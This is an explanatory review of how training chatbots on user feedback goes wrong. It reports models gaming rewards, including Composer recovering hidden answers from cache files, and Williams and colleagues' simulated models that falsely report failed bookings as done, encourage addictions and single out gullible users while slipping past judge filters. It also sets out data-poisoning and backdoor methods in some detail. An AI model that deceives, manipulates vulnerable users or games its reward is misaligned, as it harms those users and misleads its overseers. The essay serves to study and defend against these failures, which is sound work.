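User behaviour can be misread even when a system tracks many kinds of it. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, track 39 user behaviours for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree with them produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from using a balanced set of 26 signals. Signs of distress also fell, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

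Zhu and colleagues released a model trained on the balanced set and tested it for three weeks with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and more users expressed insight and positive feelings. The researchers had judged the single-signal versions too risky to try on vulnerable people, so the evidence about those versions comes only from simulation.

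Monitoring can also reveal changes that the reward did not cause and that correcting the reward alone would not fix. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before their reward model scored it, yet the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Do real users make gaming harder?

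Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way a company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that gaming is harder to sustain, because people trying to get work done are "less forgiving" than a simulation. If the reward truly captures what users want, they add, raising it leads to a better model by definition. But both of Composer's failures arose because the reward did not meet that condition.

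Users' annoyance limits gaming only if it lowers the reward. Broken tool calls may well have irritated programmers, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the irritation didn't affect the reward. Cursor discovered that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring the editing rate, not by seeing the reward fall. When gaming pleases users, as GPT-4o's flattery did, their reactions will encourage it.

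Real use removes some opportunities to cheat. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is usually no leftover copy of the answer to find. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently in it.

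However, Cursor used automated monitoring tools to find the cheating on artificial tasks, so gaming in simulation can be detected. The evidence from Composer supports a narrower claim than the company's, which is that live users supply complaints and other clues that a simulation lacks. Somebody still has to record those clues and look for evasions that users don't complain about.

### Five hours between versions

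Cursor has a good technical reason to train on new data quickly. Its method uses a model's own recent behaviour to estimate how to improve it, and after an update the old data come from a different model. Jackson and colleagues say that stale data make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues also found a benefit from fresh data at Meta. They trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. In a live test, training on the latest prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on the older ones.

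Reward models can go out of date within weeks. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to 23 September 2024. It predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 57.2% in the batch of 18 October. A change in the conversations and answers the annotators were judging is a more likely explanation than a drift in their preferences. A model trained on both batches predicted 72.1% of the October choices and still 71.5% of the September ones, and one model should have struggled to fit both if annotators' tastes had simply reversed.

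Faster updates leave less time for checks. Meta's live tests of its characters lasted seven days, long enough for Cursor to release 33 checkpoints. A reward that arrives within an hour can't reflect a bug that a programmer discovers the following week, and by then dozens of newer versions may have replaced the one that wrote it. Rare reactions also take a long time to measure. If users heart 0.1% of messages, a test needs about 1.6 million messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in hearts.

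When cycles are short, it can also be hard to tell a change in the model from a change in its users. A checkpoint released in the European morning serves different programmers from one released ten hours later, so comparing their raw scores outside an A/B test would be misleading.

A company that can deploy a new checkpoint in five hours should be able to withdraw a bad one just as quickly. To catch problems that take longer to appear, it could keep a small random group of users on an older checkpoint for several weeks, then compare how much work each group finishes and how often users later rewrite the code. Users on the older checkpoint would have to wait for improvements, but the company would have a stable reference while everyone else's model kept changing.

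## Simulated users: models that learn to influence the people who rate them

Composer's broken tool calls avoided bad rewards without influencing anyone, but a model can also earn better ratings by influencing the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would teach a model to do this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024). They used simulated users because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

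### Four settings and a simulated thumb

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them in four settings:

- **Therapy:** someone describes a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants support.
- **Booking:** someone asks for a flight or a table, but the booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.
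- **Advice:** someone wonders whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** someone asks a question that reveals their political views.

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Real users give a thumbs-up only occasionally, and the simulators were bad at imitating this. The researchers therefore counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

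At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging users' addictions. It told one user, a pharmacist, that selling medicine from her workplace to pay for gambling was a clever plan, and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk users out of their plans. It made simulated users more likely to take risky actions by leaving out the drawbacks, and it agreed with even the most extreme political opinions. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

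KTO can therefore lead a model from safe behaviour to a harmful strategy if users reward that strategy. The simulation does not measure how often real users would reward it, because the researchers built the rewards in.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues then gave most of the therapy users sensible profiles, which described them as independent, and these users rated honest help highly. The rest, whom the researchers call "gameable", had profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else appropriately.

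A profile that calls someone gullible is an obvious clue, so the researchers tried other profiles, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. When profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red, and learned this faster than when profiles mentioned gullibility. The model could also target users without a profile. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next, and 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

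A hypothetical example shows why training favours targeting susceptible users and why averages hide it. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 30% of the time, while susceptible users approve of honest advice 40% of the time and harmful encouragement 95% of the time.

| What the model does | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
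|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 30% | 95% | 31.3% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 95% | 80.3% |

Targeting gets the highest approval. A company would see approval rise by 1.1 points and might well take this for a small improvement. Someone who read fifty random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰). A safety test would turn up none if its invented users showed no signs of susceptibility.

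The model doesn't need to be certain whom it is talking to. If q is the chance that a user is susceptible, encouragement earns more approval when

95q + 30(1 − q) > 40q + 80(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 48%. Suppose that 90% of susceptible users and 1% of ordinary users use a certain phrase. Among 10,000 people, 180 susceptible users and 98 ordinary ones will use it, so q is 65% for that group and the model does best by encouraging all 278. If 10% of ordinary users use the phrase, q falls to 16% and honest advice wins. Being rare protects susceptible users only if they are hard to recognise.

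Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no differently from the original model. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse. But one of the sycophancy tests consists of quiz questions, and in the other the model comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions, so neither resembles a conversation with someone who wants permission to gamble.

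### What the safeguards achieved

The researchers first tried adding safety data, in which people had judged some answers better or more harmless than others, to every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful as before. But it scored better on the public tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the safeguard had worked.

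They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still missed much of this behaviour. In the therapy setting, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the judge had let through.

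A judge that can recognise overt harm could at least help a developer monitor the model's conversations with its own users, which outside testers can't see. An auditor could also send the model the same request with different user profiles and compare the answers, as Williams and colleagues did with two nearly identical profiles to illustrate the targeting. But the auditor would have to guess which details matter, and might never think of a favourite colour.

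Reading the model's reasoning would be less reliable. When the researchers asked the model to write private notes before answering, the notes almost always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user. The researchers caution that such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't always fail, and people who take up smoking or gambling don't always have a good experience. They reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. The 2% experiment supports this, provided that the minority is recognisable and consistent enough for training to pick out.

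Later research gives reasons to doubt simulated ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of research that finds simulated users too predictable and cooperative.

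It is unclear whether these faults exaggerate the danger. A predictable simulated user should be easier to exploit than a real one, whose ratings are noisy. But a model has less to gain from manipulating a simulator that already approves of nearly everything.

Evidence from real people supports parts of the argument. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. However, choosing a sympathetic chatbot doesn't show that people would reward one for encouraging theft.

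Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. A problem this rare would be easy to miss in an average. The risk was higher when users seemed vulnerable. Targeting by the model would produce this pattern, but so could vulnerable people asking for different things. No published study appears to have tested whether training on real users' ratings makes a model treat susceptible people differently when they make the same request.

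### From gaming a rating to changing a preference

Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, by which they mean a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Their simulated users' standards were fixed, and the model learned to meet them. Induced drift, where the model changes the preferences it is trained on, probably takes longer. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase.

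But using a chatbot can change people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

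Most of that gap seems to have come from the people who talked to a person. According to the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, 68% of those who talked to the AI and 62% of those who talked to a person had chosen the AI beforehand. If the questions asked before and after are comparable, the first group's preferences hardly changed, while the second group's shifted strongly towards people.

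A 28-day experiment with OpenAI provides better evidence of change over time. The researchers assigned people to talk to ChatGPT every day about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, and analysed 981 of them. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues changed as follows:

| Assigned topic | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
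| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group and by only 1.5 in the impersonal one. These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants later turned to for support. The final sample included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If the three groups were about equal in size, the initial 11-point difference between the personal and impersonal groups is larger than random assignment would normally produce, so selective dropout may have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, but that can't fully correct for differences in who dropped out.

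Neither experiment trained a model on the participants' preferences, so they provide evidence for only half of induced drift. In the 28-day study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. If thumbs ratings also reward validation, training on them could make chatbots validate users more and strengthen that preference. But the link between validation and preferring AI is a correlation, and nobody has measured the whole process.

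### Whose preferences should count, and when?

If a model can change what people want, its developer has to decide which of those people's preferences the model should serve. Carroll and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the developer knows exactly what a person wants at every moment. In their framework, each action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", meaning the beliefs, emotions and preferences they use to judge what happens. The same person can therefore score the same action differently in different states.

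In an invented example, a writing assistant can help Ana with her weekly report. At first she wants to learn to write, so she values coaching and would rather work alone than receive a finished draft. After one finished draft, she gets used to the convenience and her preferences change permanently.

| Ana's rating of each session | Coaching | Finished draft | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 4 | 5 |
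| Once used to drafts | 1 | 8 | 5 |

If Ana judges all three sessions by her initial preferences, coaching scores 18 points and drafts score 12. If she judges each session by her preferences at the start of that session, coaching still scores 18, but drafts score 4 + 8 + 8 = 20. The better choice therefore depends on the standard, although both standards use Ana's honest ratings.

The argument for using Ana's current preferences at each session is that she is the one living through that session. The objection is that this rewards the assistant for making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run.

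Making the assistant consider only the present session would lead it to coach Ana, but it would not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait raises a reader's interest today but damages trust later, so a short-sighted system would keep using it, while one that planned further ahead would account for that damage. A short horizon also rules out good plans that take time.

People often understand their experiences better in hindsight, which is a reason to let Ana judge everything by her preferences at the end. If she ends up used to drafts, she will give three drafts 24 points. This standard ignores any objections she had before she changed, so it gives the assistant even more reason to change her.

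Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to sway them. A reasonable defense is that hindsight should count when people have learned something true, but the developer would then need to distinguish learning from persuasion, and the rating alone doesn't help with that.

As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, holding to Ana's initial preferences removes the assistant's incentive to change her, but it can also keep people in views they would otherwise outgrow. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client had come to question. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept in the same state will repeat the same preference.

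Serving a person's initial preferences can even give an assistant a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

A possible reply is to use the preferences people would have developed without the assistant, which still lets them change their minds. But this doesn't count improvements that only the assistant could bring about, and in the poet's case it still recommends poetry. A stricter rule would forbid the assistant from altering the natural course of preferences. That would prevent unwanted influence, but it could also forbid much of what a tutor or therapist is meant to do.

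**Specially chosen preferences.** A developer could instead pick the preferences that seem most trustworthy, such as those a person would have if well informed and unbiased. But somebody has to decide which preferences those are. Carroll and colleagues accept this approach when the choice leads to good behaviour, but think it is hard to get right in complex settings. Even under a well-chosen standard, the best action can be to push people away from that standard, as with the poet's ambition.

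Their own proposal avoids choosing between versions of the person. It allows only policies that every version would rate at least as highly as having no assistant, then selects one of these that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The objection is that often only doing nothing passes. In Ana's case, three sessions without help score 15 under either set of preferences. Coaching scores 3 with the later Ana, drafts score 12 with the first, and every mixture scores below 15 with one or the other. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no helpful action passes, the developer should ask whether to build the system at all.

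### Separating induced from independent drift

Whichever standard a developer chooses, it helps to know how much of a change in preferences the model caused. Developers can rarely tell this from ordinary feedback records. For example, Sharma and colleagues found an unexplained rise in risky conversations in Claude's ratings. A shift towards riskier subjects could not explain the whole rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but built up over several months. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, which would be pool change, or using Claude may have made people more willing to confide in it and seek its advice, which would be closer to induced drift.

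Randomly assigning people to different versions of a model removes much of this uncertainty. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used versions that sought or avoided a relationship with the user to varying degrees, and tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. The analysis separates overall change over time from change that differs between versions. If similar people stay in each group, only the versions can explain those differences.

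A change that appears in every group is harder to interpret. It could come from the news, from other products, or from something every version of the system does. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of relationship advice from personalised and ordinary chatbots, found that many effects appeared in every condition, and suggests repeated exposure as a possible cause. Testing that explanation requires a comparison group of people who don't use the system.

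Suppose a company randomly gives people a new version of a model, an old version or no access. After three months, approval of the same stored answers has fallen by 8 points in the first group, 5 in the second and 3 in the third. Comparing only the two versions would give an effect of 3 points. But approval would have fallen by 3 points without any access, so the new version caused 5 of the 8 points in its group. This matches how Carroll and colleagues define influence, as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

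A company can't easily withhold a chatbot that is already public, but it could recruit people who have never used it and give half of them access, or delay a new feature for a random group of existing users. Some people without access will use a competitor's chatbot, so the comparison with them will measure only what this product adds. The company would also need final ratings from people who stopped using the model. If people who dislike its answers quit, the remaining users will seem to have grown fonder of it even if nobody's preferences have changed.

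## Poisoning experiments: what a few dishonest accounts can teach a model

In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to exploit the people who rated it. People can also exploit a model by approving answers they know to be false, so that training makes those answers more common. This is a form of poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues (2025) asked how much poisoning one person could do through an ordinary chat account. They released the study in July 2025, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists a revised version for 2026.

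Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the training data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two examples. In RankPoison, a dishonest annotator reverses preference labels so that harmful answers rank higher. PoisonBench measures how a model's behaviour changes as the share of corrupted preference data grows.

Hilel and colleagues gave their attacker much less power. The attacker chooses the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every answer. A model seldom produces the particular falsehood an attacker wants to spread on its own, but a prompt can lead it to write the falsehood some of the time, and the attacker's votes can then reward those answers. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would later repeat the falsehood to people whose prompts contained no trace of the attack.

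Such a campaign would barely change the overall approval rate. If 80% of 10,000 honest votes are thumbs-up and an attacker adds 100 more thumbs-up votes, the rate rises to 80.2%.

### What the votes taught two small models

The researchers used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr and a Qwen model. They usually trained on 2,000 examples, 10% from the attack and the rest from ordinary feedback. Most runs used KTO. Two kinds of attack promoted false claims, about invented animals and financial news, and a third rewarded insecure code.

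| Test after training | Share of poisoned examples | Attacker's answer, before | Attacker's answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, multiple choice | 10% | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the variant |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 10% | 34% | 80.7% |
| False financial news, multiple choice | about 1% (100 with 10,000 clean) | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 10% | (not compared here) | 60% |
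| Invented animals and news, open-ended | 10 to 40% | (not compared here) | Mostly a return to what the model knew before |
| Open-ended answers, largest run | 50% (5,000 of 10,000) | (not compared here) | 16% |

In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between the attacker's claim and a sound answer, so random guessing would pick the claim 50% of the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model went from almost always rejecting the claim about the invented animal to choosing it about as often as the sound answer. The variant that reached 65% tied the claim more closely to the test question. For the financial news, the model started at 34%, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to the tendency of small models to make things up when a question is vague.

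The insecure code skipped the check that a program is connected to the website it asked for, which can let an outsider read or alter the data. The program otherwise works, so a programmer could easily copy the code without noticing the flaw. This attack also succeeded when the model wrote freely, which makes it the most worrying result.

The attacks on facts were much weaker when the questions were not multiple choice. When the researchers asked what the invented animal was, or what had happened in the markets, the model generally answered as it would have before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers, but no attacker with a few accounts could supply half of a large company's feedback.

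Results with DPO were weak too. Hilel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test and report 11% for the multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the new rate or the increase from the old one. They call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but on either reading the effects look small next to 51% and 65%. The results still suggest that the vulnerability isn't limited to KTO.

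### Choosing a false answer and writing one

A model can come to prefer a false sentence over a true one and still almost never write it. Suppose a model asked about the animal has a 1-in-a-million chance of writing the attacker's exact sentence and a 19-in-a-million chance of writing the true answer used in the test. If it chooses between the two in proportion to those chances, it picks the false one 5% of the time. If training then makes the false sentence 35 times as likely, the model will choose it 65% of the time (35 / 54), but the sentence will appear in only 35 of a million answers when the model writes freely.

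The starting point is different for code, because programmers do sometimes skip the security check and the model has learned from their code. If the model initially wrote the insecure version in 4% of its solutions, multiplying the odds by the same 35 would raise this to 59%. These figures are invented, but they fit the researchers' explanation that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to overturn what it knows.

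*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a different attack, in which 10% of the pairs used for DPO training rewarded negative remarks about AI on certain topics. Here too, the models learned to rank the attacker's preferred answers higher but usually did not produce them. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in likelihood between two answers, which the model can do without making the preferred one likely.

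DPO does not prevent poisoning, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 8% of the data planted the attacker's answers in a small model that handles images and text, and the effect lasted through five passes over the training data. That attacker could prepare the preference data, which someone who only votes cannot do.

### The number of poisoned examples against their share

Hilel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect on the financial questions, and diluting them with 10,000 clean ones still left the false answer at 73%. Honest users who far outnumber a few attackers therefore protect a popular product less than they would if the effect depended on the share.

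They suggest that all the poisoned examples push the model in one direction, while most clean examples push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the attack. A rough formula makes the argument easier to check. Let n be the number of poisoned examples, each pushing towards the false answer with strength s. Let m be the number of honest examples about the same question, each pushing back with strength t, and let N be the number of unrelated honest examples, each with a small accidental effect of typical size u. If the effects simply add up, the total push towards the false answer is about

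ns − mt ± u√N

With s = 1, u = 0.1 and no honest examples on the same question, 100 poisoned examples give a push of 100, and 10,000 unrelated examples shift it by about 10 in either direction. The unrelated examples' accidental effects mostly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of N. But with t = 1, 50 honest examples on the same question would halve the push, and 150 would reverse it. Poisoning should therefore be easiest on questions that honest users rarely ask. On a popular subject, honest feedback grows along with the product, so the share of votes on that subject should matter again.

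*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the largest test of whether a few bad examples can change a model, though it concerns documents used in training before anyone votes on the model's answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular string of characters, a kind of triggered behaviour known as a backdoor. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

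Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in later training. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public service. In both cases the attacker wrote complete examples. The trigger also helped the attack, because ordinary data don't contain it and so never contradict what the attack teaches, whereas they can contradict a false claim about the stock market.

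An experiment with false facts about countries supports the part of the argument about unrelated data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained poisoned models further on either true statements about the affected countries or statements about other countries. The models favoured the correct fact in all 165 comparisons after training on the true statements, but in only 9 after the same amount of training on other countries.

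Later work has found exceptions to the rule about numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short, harmless-looking answers while secretly favouring a target such as Catholicism, then removed every visible reference to the target. Other models trained on these answers came to favour it too. The share of poisoned examples mattered here, since 2,000 with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. This is plausibly because the poison was a slight slant across everyday answers, which clean answers in the same style counteracted. In the formula, adding clean data would then increase m and not just N. Draganov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

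Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer everything in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests contained a different name or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

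Their explanation is that the poisoned data alone leave two possible causes for the German. If the task contributes a and the name b, the poisoned examples show only that a + b = 1, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. The clean lists involve the same task without the German, which pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1. The name then works as a trigger in any conversation. Unrelated clean data did not create the effect by themselves, and the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

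Something similar could work against a dishonest voter. The voter wants the false answer to appear in ordinary conversations, but the votes are attached to unusual prompts. Honest feedback on the same subject might teach the model to give the false answer only to those prompts. None of these studies tested this with votes, and the carry-over that Hilel and colleagues observed shows that a model can't be relied on to keep the two kinds of prompt separate.

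An attacker's votes affect the model only if they are used in training. If a company collects 10 million votes, it may train on a random million of them, which would include about 10 of an attacker's 100 votes. To get 100 into training, the attacker would need to cast about 1,000, and more if the company collected more votes but still trained on a million.

### How a poisoned model passes general tests

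Hilel and colleagues also gave their models TinyMMLU, a short version of a broad general-knowledge test. The score stayed at about 60% after the invented-animal attack and was two points higher after the false-news attack. A developer who relied on this test would have approved both models.

A broad test can miss such an attack. If only one question in a 1,000-question test touches the attacked subject, a fully successful attack lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. At a score of 60%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.5 points. A test on the subject itself is far more sensitive. With thirty independent questions before training and thirty after, a rise in false answers from 34% to 73% would be more than three times its standard error.

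Backdoors are even harder to find, because ordinary tests don't include the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3% for clean ones. With one of the two attack designs, the backdoor survived several later stages of clean training, including DPO.

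The share of poisoned data does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the text that models learned from and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative loss was roughly

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it had trained. The loss shrinks towards nothing as the share falls, whatever the number of corrupted examples. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than a targeted attack needs and did not measure targeted attacks. Taken together with the results of Souly and colleagues, their formula suggests that a growing data set can protect the average quality of a model while leaving one narrow behaviour exposed.

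### How far this applies to commercial chatbots

Hilel and colleagues tried one step of the attack on a commercial model, GPT-5, and got it to write the false answer in 43% of attempts, which would give an attacker many false answers to vote on. They could not test the next step because only OpenAI can train GPT-5 on its users' votes. They also acknowledge that companies may have private safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate.

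Larger models are not obviously safer. Souly and colleagues did not need more documents to poison larger models, and Draganov and colleagues' attack affected more targets in a 27-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones. But commercial training differs from these experiments in more than model size. OpenAI combines ratings with rewards for correctness and safety, so a false claim that earned thumbs-ups could still score poorly on those other measures. Meta and OpenAI also use reactions to train a reward model, which they then use to train the chatbot, whereas Hilel and colleagues trained the model directly on the votes. A hundred unusual votes might have no effect on a reward model, or they might lead it to favour false answers of that kind more widely, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

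The study therefore gives good evidence that votes on contrived prompts can change how a small model responds to normal ones. It gives only weak evidence that one person could make a leading chatbot state an invented fact, because even the small models seldom did so when they wrote freely. The danger is more credible for habits a model already has, such as insecure shortcuts in code, and for subjects on which a company receives little honest feedback.

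### Limits on each account

If about a hundred examples are enough, the most direct defence is to stop one account from supplying them all. If each account were limited to five training votes on any subject, an attacker would need twenty accounts to reach a hundred. Hilel and colleagues did not test such a limit, so the argument for it is based on this arithmetic and their finding that the number of examples matters.

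Whether a limit on each account's votes works depends on its size and the period it covers. A limit of 0.1% of all votes still allows one account a thousand votes in a set of a million. The limit also has to cover a long enough period. A company that retrained every five hours, as Cursor does, and allowed each account five votes per cycle would accept 165 votes from a single account in a week.

Honest enthusiasts would lose influence as well. On Chatbot Arena, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, and nothing suggests that most of those votes were dishonest. Limiting votes per subject would reduce enthusiasts' influence less than limiting their total votes, because they usually ask about many subjects, while an attacker has to keep returning to one. Neither limit stops someone who can open accounts cheaply, so a company would also need to recognise accounts that act together.

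### Removing near-duplicates and suspicious examples

An attacker who wants to teach a model one claim has to repeat it, and this leaves a pattern. In the test with the invented animal, the poisoned answers were all variations on a single sentence. A program that groups similar examples and keeps only a few from each group would probably have removed most of them, though the researchers did not try this.

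Removing repeated examples can discard honest feedback, because honest users also repeat one another. If a hundred people approve of the same correct answer, discarding ninety-five of those approvals loses real evidence and leaves fewer honest examples that could counter an attack. It would be safer to remove repeats within each account first, and to compare accounts only where a group of similar examples is unusually large for its subject. A filter can also remove most of the poison and still fail. If an attacker supplies 1,000 examples and a filter catches 90%, 100 remain, the same number that had a measurable effect in the financial news experiment.

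Evidence on filters in general is mixed. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combine text and images. When 20% of the data were poisoned, it found every poisoned example, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4%. But its rules can miss small sets of poisoned examples, the kind a few dishonest accounts would produce.

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven data-level defences, and none consistently stopped their attack. Word counts and a language model acting as judge caught every example of an older attack that inserts an odd word. Against their own attack, the same methods flagged no more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer helped somewhat. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion on 44% of questions, down from 64%, and a smaller version's preference for Ronald Reagan fell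 from 78% to 24%. Removing near-duplicates would probably do less, since this attack doesn't depend on repeated wording.

An attack through dishonest votes is harder to hide than the one in *Phantom Transfer*, which worked through answers in which the target never appeared. In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, the answer that received the vote contained the false claim or the insecure line of code, so a filter that checked approved answers for factual errors and known security faults could find it.

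### Testing the subjects that people voted on

The company can also test the trained model. It doesn't know which subject an attacker has chosen, but the attack must appear somewhere in the feedback it collects. It could group the votes by subject, write a few plain questions about each group that has grown quickly or contains unusual prompts, and ask the model those questions before and after training. Hilel and colleagues' results are evidence that this works once the subject is known, because their tests on the subject detected changes that TinyMMLU missed.

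The form of the test also matters. Multiple-choice questions revealed damage to the models' knowledge, most of which open-ended questions would have missed. For code, the company would need to have the model write whole programs, since that is how people use it, and check them for faults.

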